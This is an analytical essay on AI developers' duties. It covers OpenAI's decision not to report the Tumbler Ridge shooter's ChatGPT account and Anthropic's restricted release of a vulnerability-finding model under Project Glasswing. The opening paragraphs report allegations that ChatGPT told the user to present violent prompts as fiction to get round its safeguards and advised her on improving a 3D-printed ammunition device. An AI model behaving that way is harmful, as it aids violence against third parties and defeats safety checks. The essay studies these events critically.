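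Other allegations concern what ChatGPT did. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges that it advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction to avoid its safeguards. He also alleges that its last message to her came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If these allegations are true, OpenAI's product helped create the danger, and OpenAI may be responsible for that whether or not it had a duty to warn anyone. Whether it had that duty would still be in question even if ChatGPT had answered every prompt perfectly.

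In a motion to dismiss the suits, filed on 6 or 7 December (reports differ), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and had urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. It also said that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI says that she complained about ChatGPT's safer replies after updates in autumn 2025, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

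These figures are stronger evidence against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her than against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. Refusing a user's prompts 1,800 times gives the developer a good deal of warning, though we don't know how many of those prompts were about real violence. Someone can also plan a school shooting without naming the school. But the conversation about timing took place long after the ban, so it can't show what the reviewers should have concluded in June 2025.

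The courts have so far dealt with procedure. In September OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the first suits so that British Columbia's courts could hear them. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes OpenAI's argument that the shooting involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. That may be a good reason to hold the trial there, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to tell nobody, because these were the institutions that could have acted on a warning.

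On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a federal law on stored communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and she found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal law applied to ChatGPT. She allowed redactions of detailed guidance on making weapons and explosives, and of some references to other people. She did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. The court will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

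### OpenAI's new referral policy

When OpenAI banned the account, its policy was to call the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by the law professor Michael Geist in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, criticised how the company assessed both credibility and imminence, as The Logic reported, and threatened legislation if it did not change.

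OpenAI announced changes within days. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* describes a letter in which the company said it had spent several months refining its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI said it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 under its "enhanced law enforcement referral protocol" (quoted in The Logic). It also said that its criteria had become more flexible, that it would set up direct contact with the Canadian authorities, and that it was improving its detection of banned users who return. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked the company to go further by re-examining every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsidering whether the RCMP should see it.

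OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account shows that the old threshold was a choice and that OpenAI could have referred it at the time. It doesn't prove that the reviewers were negligent, because the account looks more alarming to anyone who knows what happened later.

Imminence is an odd requirement for a duty to warn, because eight months' notice gives the police, doctors and family far more time to act than a few minutes' notice. The best argument for it is that predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, and many people who write about violence one summer have lost interest by the next. But a test of whether the threat is credible already accounts for this, so a separate imminence test mostly excludes threats that others would have time to prevent.

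### When the law requires someone to control another person

Under American common law, a person generally has no duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. If you overhear a stranger in a café planning a murder and say nothing, you have behaved terribly, but the victim's family probably can't sue you. The main exception is a special relationship, either with the dangerous person, as a jailer has with a prisoner, or with the potential victim, as a school has with its pupils. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a court must find such a relationship, or some other recognised source of a duty to protect, before asking whether policy reasons should limit the duty. Neither foreseeing the harm nor being the only person who could prevent it is enough to create a duty, so Goodin's vulnerability principle is not a basis for liability.

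The California Supreme Court applied the exception to therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her. The court held that if a therapist finds, or by the standards of the profession should have found, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling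 the police or taking some other step.

The psychologist in *Tarasoff* told the police, which is what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done, but the court still thought he might not have done enough. The case also complicates the usual picture of a special duty, because the psychologist had a duty to Tarasoff through his relationship with his patient, Poddar, even though he had no relationship with her. A similar argument for Tumbler Ridge would rest on OpenAI's relationship with its user, so the victims would not need to have had any connection with the company.

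Two decisions in 1980 reached different results on whether there is a duty to warn when the victims cannot be named. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, a California county had custody of a juvenile offender who said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. The county released him to his mother without warning her, the police or local parents, and within a day he killed a neighbour's small son. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no identifiable child. It feared that announcing every release of this kind would produce "a cacophony of warnings" that did little to protect anyone. Justice Tobriner, who had written the main opinion in *Tarasoff*, dissented. He thought the county could at least have warned the mother, so that she knew to watch her son.

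In *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, a psychiatric patient bought a shotgun, left treatment against his doctors' advice and fired into a crowded nightclub in Omaha, killing a man he had never met. A federal court in Nebraska refused to dismiss a claim over the Veterans Administration's treatment of him. It held that therapists can have a duty to people they cannot name if they could foresee an unreasonable risk to a class of people that included the victims. But Nebraska's Supreme Court later limited the duty to reasonably identifiable victims, and a California statute does the same for therapists there.

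Canada's Supreme Court took a middle position in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which also came from British Columbia. A man accused of attacking a prostitute in Vancouver had told a psychiatrist, whom his own lawyer had hired, that he planned to kill others. The court allowed disclosure despite legal privilege, partly because the threat was to an identifiable group, even though no victim was named. The judges ruled only on whether the psychiatrist was allowed to disclose the threat and did not hold that he had to.

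### Is OpenAI like a therapist?

In its December motion, OpenAI argues that it doesn't have the duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person", according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny quotes. This argument combines a claim about OpenAI's relationship with its users and a claim about the victims.

Unlike OpenAI, a therapist is trained to assess a patient, meets her repeatedly and can often start the process of admitting her to hospital. OpenAI runs a general-purpose product, and no employee will ever know anything about most of the people who use it. If every conversation with ChatGPT created a relationship like a therapist's, OpenAI would have that relationship with more people than any health service in the world treats.

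But the psychologist in *Tarasoff* also had little control over his patient, who stopped coming to see him. He did have knowledge of his patient, and by June 2025 OpenAI had some knowledge of its user. It had a written record of what the user had said, which few therapists have, and it employed people to judge whether such records called for a referral to the police. So the comparison with a therapist is poor for an ordinary user but much better for one whose conversations those employees had read.

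In litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the same attack says the constitutional right to free speech can't protect the company. The review makes it harder for OpenAI to plead ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, although its reviewers may have honestly misjudged what they read.

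The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by creating a referral process. American law sometimes holds people liable for carelessly performing a protective service they chose to provide, particularly if others relied on it or the carelessness made the danger worse. This resembles Dunfee's argument from a firm's social programmes, but it is stronger because the purpose of reviewing threats is to prevent attacks like this one. However, nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew about the process, so they can hardly have relied on it. The argument could also give companies a reason not to read conversations, since they could avoid the duty that way unless they also had a duty to find out about threats.

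### Does it matter that nobody could name the victims?

If the only way to protect people is to warn them, whoever gives the warning has to know who they are. That is why identifiability mattered in *Tarasoff*, where a telephone call to one family might have saved a life. At Tumbler Ridge, the obvious call was to the police, who would have needed to know who held the account and what she had written, but not who her victims would be.

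This makes OpenAI's position easier than that of the jam maker, who doesn't know which jar will cause harm or whom it will hurt. OpenAI knew which account was dangerous, and a successful intervention there would have protected everyone its user might have attacked. Philosophers disagree about whether victims who can't be named have weaker claims than those who can, but even a weak claim is enough to justify a phone call when the source of the danger is known.

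In *Stewart v. Pettie* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a bar that serves a customer too much alcohol can owe a duty to other people on the road. The bar does not have to know which of them the customer will hit. The comparison with OpenAI is limited because the bar helped make the driver dangerous by selling the drink. It fits best if ChatGPT did encourage or advise Van Rootselaar.

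Identifiability may still be useful evidence. Someone who names a target has perhaps thought more about the attack than someone who writes vaguely about shooting people, and the named target can confirm that there is a quarrel. The *Thompson* court's worry about volume is also reasonable. These are reasons to ask how credible a threat is, but a vague threat can be credible too, for example if the user has access to guns. A rule that ignored every threat without a named victim would miss many school shootings, because someone who plans to attack a school may not care which pupils they shoot.

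So OpenAI's second claim may succeed in court, especially in California, but it is weak as a moral defence. If the reviewers had good reason to think the danger was real, a general duty to rescue when it requires little sacrifice was enough to require a call. A stranger who had read the same messages would have had the same duty. OpenAI's sole capacity was also less complete than that of the man with the only rope, because it could report the danger but only others could visit the house, offer treatment or remove a gun. The victims therefore depended on OpenAI indirectly, since they needed it to pass on what it knew and then needed the police to act well.

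### How many innocent people would a reporting rule expose?

OpenAI could easily have called the police, but most of the burden of a reporting rule falls on users who were never going to hurt anyone. To use invented figures, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 will write about violence and carry out a serious attack within a year. An automated system that flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 45 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people.

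Human reviewers then read the flagged accounts. If they refer every threat that seems credible, they refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged innocent users. If a threat must also seem imminent, those shares fall to 20% and 0.02%.

| What the company refers | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Innocent people referred | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 45 | 5 | 500,000 | 11,111 |
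| Credible threats | 36 | 14 | 5,000 | 139 |
| Credible and imminent threats | 9 | 41 | 100 | 11 |

Nobody could defend referring half a million people to the police. The choice between the other two rules is harder. Under the looser one, the developer refers 27 more attackers and 4,900 more innocent people, or about 181 innocent people for each extra attacker. The police won't stop every attacker referred to them. If they stop one in three, the looser rule prevents nine more attacks, with about 544 more innocent people referred for each attack prevented.

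Whether that is too many depends on how the police respond. Preventing a massacre would justify 544 awkward phone calls in which an officer apologises and then deletes the file. But if armed police arrive at the homes of 544 people, some of them in a mental-health crisis, the police may well kill somebody. A company therefore can't set its threshold sensibly without knowing what the police do with its referrals, which is one reason why direct contact with the Canadian authorities could matter as much as the new criteria.

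The example also shows that even if OpenAI's investigators thought the threat credible, their judgement may prove little. Under the looser rule, reviewers who do their work well are still wrong about 139 of every 140 people they refer. But a 1 in 140 chance that someone will commit a mass shooting is about 70,000 times the average user's chance of 1 in 10 million, and people evacuate stations over smaller risks. It justifies enquiries by someone with the right training, but falls far short of justifying treating the person as a criminal.

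Reviewers matter more than scanning in this model. If they referred 0.1% of the innocent people flagged instead of 1%, while still catching 36 attackers, the number wrongly referred would fall from 5,000 to 500. Outsiders need figures like these to judge whether a real policy is reasonable.

### Privacy and its limits

Geist responds to the shooting by calling for more transparency rather than more reporting to the police, as his title indicates. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, often because they don't want to tell anybody else. Some will stop if they expect the police to read what they write. A global company would also have to decide whether to send reports to governments that call protest "violence".

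One reply is that OpenAI had already intruded on Van Rootselaar's privacy when its software scanned her conversations and its staff read them. A referral reveals more, and to a body with far more power over her. But a company that reads a private threat and only closes the account has already done much of the harm to the user's privacy, and it gives other people little protection because the user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

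Another reply is that confidentiality is essential to therapists' work, and yet the court in *Tarasoff* wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It accepted that therapists would issue some unnecessary warnings because it thought the lives that might be saved mattered more. Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted that the rule would make violence more likely because patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts.

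Some evidence supports Clark's view. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted such rules at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This is far from conclusive, because states differ in many ways that affect their murder rates. A chatbot also isn't a treatment, and it is less clear that talking to one makes a violent person safer. But the worry about driving people away still applies to chatbots. If OpenAI's account is right, Van Rootselaar said she would switch to another model just because ChatGPT's replies had become too cautious. A user who fears the police could do the same, or could run a freely available model on her own computer, where nobody else would see her conversations.

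I don't find either side's general argument decisive, but privacy is a much stronger objection to scanning more conversations than to acting on one that trained staff have already read and found alarming.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026) offers a different reply, arguing that a developer has fiduciary obligations, including one to monitor for patterns of harm. A fiduciary must act loyally in the interests of someone who has to trust them, as a lawyer must for a client. If the paper is right, a developer that never monitored for these patterns would be neglecting its duty to its users. Looking for patterns can also be less intrusive than looking for suspects. If many users get violent material by calling it fiction, the developer can fix the weakness without reporting any of them.

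The fiduciary argument helps third parties less than it seems to. A fiduciary owes loyalty to the person who trusts it, so the argument supports monitoring for the users' sake, and other people benefit only when their interests coincide with the users'. They may have coincided at Tumbler Ridge. Corley said ChatGPT's user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, and the user died in the attack she carried out. A loyal adviser would have tried to stop her for her own sake. But a user who plans to poison a rival and collect the insurance has no interest in being found out, or none he would recognise, and loyalty to him is if anything a reason to keep quiet. Lawyers already face this problem, and the American Bar Association's model rules let them break a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but don't require it. The developer's reason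 to call the police about the poisoner has to come from what it owes his rival.

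## Project Glasswing: choosing who is protected first

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, knew of thousands of dangerous flaws in software that much of the world relies on, because it had built the model that found them. It couldn't help everyone at once, so it had to choose whom to help first.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled people could beat the model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting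 to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Because Mythos Preview could help attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic gave access only to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could get a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

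In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many of them worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, which the first group had barely covered. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

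Places were scarce because anyone with access might misuse the model or let an attacker steal their login. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of letting an attacker in during a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. Unlike an extra dose of an AIDS drug, each extra place therefore adds a little risk for everyone outside the programme.

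### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Most modern software contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. The maintainers who look after this code are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results in May in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Stage reached by May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
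| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The numbers fall mainly because people take so long to check and fix flaws. About nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real, but only 62% deserved the model's rating of high or critical. Nobody had yet assessed the other 4,450. The 530 reports include some flaws outside the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic for unchecked results.

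Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. The programme was also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity by 22 May and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 suspected flaws, 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 patches. The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%. But there were more than six new reports for every new patch, so the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these unpatched flaws may be false alarms, because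 Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and calls this "a staggering failure". Anthropic evidently counts fixes differently in its dashboard and its ledger, but most reported flaws have no patch on either count. Garrity also treats more than 1,600 duplicates as evidence that others found the flaws first. He seems to have misread the term, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic's own models had found more than once.

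### Does Anthropic owe the maintainers help?

Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a hospital's database software. The hospital's patients are indirect dependants, and they are no safer until Anthropic reports the flaw, a maintainer writes a patch, and the hospital installs it. Publishing the patch can increase the danger if the hospital is slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

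If Anthropic has a duty to protect the patients, it can't fulfil that duty just by sending reports that nobody has time to read. Several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Slower reporting need not leave users in danger for longer.

Suppose a volunteer receives ten reports of serious flaws on the same day and can write one patch every two weeks. She will finish on day 140. If Anthropic publishes every flaw after 90 days, she will have patched six by then, and attackers can read about the other four. If Anthropic instead sends one report every two weeks, starting with the most dangerous, she still finishes on day 140, but no flaw becomes public before she has patched it. Holding reports back does have a drawback if another volunteer could have taken some of them, or if seeing all ten together would have revealed a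 common cause.

In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to pace its reports to "what maintainers can actually absorb". But the same policy cuts the deadline for high and critical flaws from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from January 2027, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. In the example, the volunteer would have patched only two of the ten flaws by day 30. Coopersmith reported that GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, made the same cut to its deadline in July. A short deadline is reasonable when attackers work faster, but it is fair to volunteers only if Anthropic keeps its promise about pace.

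In October Anthropic launched a service for projects that want reports without waiting for a human check. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Garrity notes that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports it received from the service. Maintainers who join do checks that Anthropic used to pay for, though joining is optional.

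Pacing reports doesn't help volunteer maintainers work faster, but money might. Besides its $4 million in cash, Anthropic contributed to $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies and divisions, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund it added in August. Like the earlier $100 million, this fund consists of credits for using Anthropic's models. Credits can help maintainers write patches, but they don't pay them to take a month off work to test the patches. If the $4 million were spread evenly over the 680 projects that have received reports, each would get less than $6,000.

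Anthropic owes maintainers more than this because the reports it sends create much of the work, and because it needs that work done to protect users, just as Merck needed someone to carry its river blindness drug to remote villages. The Atlantic Council argues that AI developers should build lasting support for open-source projects rather than use them as a testing ground to win business customers.

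Other companies should pay too, because banks and cloud providers use open-source code for free and benefit from every patch. The Linux Foundation (2026) set up a shared response team called Akrites in June, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and JPMorganChase among its founding members. Some open-source developers feared that Akrites would publish its own versions of projects that were slow to fix flaws. Wheeler (2026) replied on a security mailing list that Akrites had promised to send its fixes back to the original projects. The developers' fear is understandable, since volunteers gave their code away without promising to patch it within 30 days.

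### A bank or a hospital network

Anthropic also had to decide which organisations would get the model first. Suppose it has one place left this month and two applicants. All the figures are invented.

| | Large bank | Small hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| People who rely on it | 30 million | 400,000 |
| Chance of a serious attack this year without access | 2% | 20% |
| Chance with access | 1% | 10% |
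| Effect of an attack | Customers can't use their accounts for two days | A week of cancelled treatment and 20 deaths |
| Expected number of people spared an attack | 300,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented | 0 | 2 |

If the aim is to protect the most people, the bank should get the place. If the aim is to help the worst-off first, the hospital network should get it, because its patients have the most to lose and it is less able to defend itself. A third option is to toss a coin, which gives both an equal chance. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that when we can't save everyone, the larger group doesn't automatically have the better claim, and that a coin toss shows each person equal concern.

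Anthropic's figure of 100 million people is closest to the first rule. It counts the people an attack could affect but leaves out how likely the attack is, how badly it would hurt them and how much access would help. On that measure, the bank is 75 times as important as the hospital network. Adjusting for how much access reduces the chance of an attack cuts the ratio to 7.5, but this still gives a locked bank account the same weight as a cancelled operation.

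In this example the hospital network should get the place, because preventing two deaths matters more than sparing 300,000 people two days without access to their bank accounts. The answer might change if the bank also handled pharmacy payments and people couldn't buy medicine. A coin toss would ignore a large difference in need, though it would be a fair way to choose between two hospital networks with similar claims.

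Size matters more when an organisation writes software for others. If the bank and the hospital network use the same operating system, giving the model to the system's maker helps protect both. This is a good reason to have started with Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, but a weaker reason to have included JPMorganChase, since securing a bank's own code mostly protects its customers.

Putting the worst-off first is difficult in practice, because a hospital with no security staff may not be able to use the model. In Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026), Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, said more generally that organisations need to know where to start as well as have access.

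In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to build Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers receive suggested patches or security alerts but can't give the model instructions. This can protect a small hospital while adding much less risk of misuse than direct access would, so Anthropic has less need to choose between the hospital and the bank.

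### Who complained, and how Anthropic answered

Some of the first complaints came from companies that run operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. An unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that the people choosing the first partners "weren't thinking in those terms". These companies had a strong case because Iran-backed hackers had recently disrupted such systems in the United States, and operators often can't shut down equipment to install a patch. The June expansion added power and water companies, and in October Anthropic recruited 11 firms for a programme to bring Claude to people who defend this equipment, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*.

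Banks outside the United States complained too. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that British banks couldn't use Mythos to test their own systems, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI opens cyber AI model to major UK banks*. But Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, which was also excluded, said that although everyone was trying to get in, "it's right that access is limited for now", according to teiss.

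Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, raised a different problem in a letter that his office published with *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He said partners had signed confidentiality agreements that stopped them from warning others about the flaws they found. A large hospital with access should be able to warn a small one that uses the same software. Tech Brew quotes Anthropic as saying that partners had asked for the agreements. In May the company said partners could share findings with other firms, government agencies, maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

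This was probably the easiest improvement Anthropic could have made, since it extended some of the benefit to outsiders without giving anyone else the model. Large American banks were already passing information to smaller banks that lacked access, according to a Reuters report summarised in East & Partners' *US Banks Accelerate Cybersecurity Upgrades Following AI Vulnerability Findings* (2026). Whatever rule a company uses to choose its partners, a confidentiality clause that stops them from warning others is hard to defend.

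### Who checks the company's choices?

Reasonable people will disagree about whether to protect the bank or the hospital network first, so how Anthropic decides also matters. Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied a similar problem in how health insurers ration treatment. They argued that when people can't agree on a principle, the decision-makers should publish their reasons, rely on considerations that the people affected can accept as relevant, and allow appeals. They also wanted someone to make sure the decision-makers met these requirements.

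Anthropic's April announcement described the kinds of organisation it had chosen but did not set out criteria under which a hospital or water company could apply. By October the company had much clearer rules. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access and the evidence needed for each. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the first level, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Glasswing's members move to the highest level, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for that level.

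The programme still falls short on appeals. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but the rules provide no review by anyone else and don't require Anthropic to give reasons. Anthropic may also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Immediate suspension makes sense when a user may be attacking a hospital, but someone else could still review the decision a week later.

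An outside reviewer would be useful because Anthropic has a financial interest in the choice. Amazon and Google, two of the launch partners, have invested in it, and Glasswing partners pay for the model once their credits run out. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose its partners for money, since almost anybody would have included Amazon and Google. But a small hospital turned away in favour of a large customer would have no way to find out why.

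If Anthropic disclosed everything, attackers could use the list of rejected applicants to find poorly protected organisations, and criminals could use the detailed rules to pose as security researchers. Anthropic could avoid both problems by publishing general criteria and giving applicants its reasons privately. It suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for this work. Such a body could hear appeals long before it was ready to run the whole programme.

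### Did Anthropic create the danger?

Eli Schwartz, an open-source developer, rejects the description of Anthropic as a rescuer, which this section has used so far. In a message quoted by Perez (2026) on the same mailing list, he wrote that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves putting users at risk. If he is right, Anthropic has a duty to prevent harm that it would otherwise cause, which is stricter than a duty to rescue. Someone who sees a stranger's dog attack two children has to help if he can do so safely. If the dog is his own, he has to pull it away even if it bites him, and he can't stop after saving one child.

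The objection is right about part of what Anthropic does. The company didn't write the flaws, and the one in OpenBSD is more than 20 years older than Anthropic. Helping to fix old flaws that attackers might find anyway is closer to rescue. But Anthropic built Mythos Preview, and it now holds a list of thousands of unpatched flaws. If thieves stole either and used it against a hospital, Anthropic would be in the position of the dog's owner. Keeping both secure is therefore a duty it owes to everyone, including people it never chose as partners, rather than an act of generosity.

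Anthropic is responsible for its own model even if, as it could argue, perhaps correctly, other companies would have built such a model anyway. In the same way, the owner of a dangerous dog has to keep the gate shut even if every house on the street has such a dog.

This also affects what Anthropic owes a hospital outside the programme. As long as Mythos Preview is secure, the hospital misses out on its help but faces no new danger from it. When Anthropic releases a similar model to the public, it adds to the danger, so the hospital has a much stronger claim to protection. Anthropic released such a model, Claude Fable 5, in June, with safeguards that block security work useful to attackers. A US export directive interrupted access shortly afterwards. The law firm Linklaters notes that users keep finding ways round such safeguards. A company that releases a model like this therefore has to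 do more for the organisations it left out than advise them to be careful.

Garrity doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggests. He has traced 442 published flaws to the company and knows of only two that attackers have used. This is weak evidence about the danger the model poses, because Anthropic reported these flaws privately to give maintainers time to fix them. It would be more useful to know what attackers could do with a similar model if maintainers had no such warning.

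### How long was Anthropic alone?

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one sooner. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found "a similar level of performance" from GPT-5.5 Cyber in simulated tasks.

OpenAI also restricted its model, through a programme for defenders called Trusted Access for Cyber. It gave nine large British banks access after Bailey's warning, and also offered the model to financial organisations in the European Union, Japan and Canada. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who works for OpenAI, said such tools "need to be in the hands of the right people", according to Retail Banker International. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide who those people were.

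Being the only one able to help, even briefly, can create a demanding duty. If a child is drowning and one man has the only rope, he must throw it even if lifeguards will arrive in ten minutes, because the child may not last that long. Anthropic's lead was valuable because defenders could use it before attackers caught up, so a week's delay mattered more in April than in October.

But the lead was too short for maintainers to deal with all the reported flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, they patched about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the nearly 4,500 still waiting, although some will need no patch. Even a year's lead would not have been enough, so paying more people to write and test patches would probably have protected users better than finding another 10,000 flaws.

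Anthropic's choices mattered less to British banks once OpenAI's programme gave them an alternative. The programme did much less for a small water company that neither developer had chosen. Both developers could now help the water company but neither was doing so, and Goodin's principle doesn't settle how far the company depended on either of them.

Until somebody else finds a particular flaw, Anthropic may still be the only one able to warn its maintainers. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but the dashboard listed only 1,862 reports under that checking process. Although some of the rest were duplicates or already known, Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it and its security firms lack the capacity. Waiting is reasonable if a maintainer has asked for time, but a shortage of people to write reports doesn't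 justify the delay, because Anthropic can afford to hire more.

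## When a government decides who may use a model: the June 2026 export directive

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which defenders would get its strongest model. On 12 June 2026, the US government took over part of that choice by ordering the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone who was not an American national. A foreign hospital might have depended on Anthropic for protection that the company could no longer legally provide, and it is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic still owed it.

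### From the order to the return of the models

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was meant only for selected Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The United States already restricted exports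 of AI chips, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier export control on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. These were more than 100 American companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the government to expand access to them and to other American partners.

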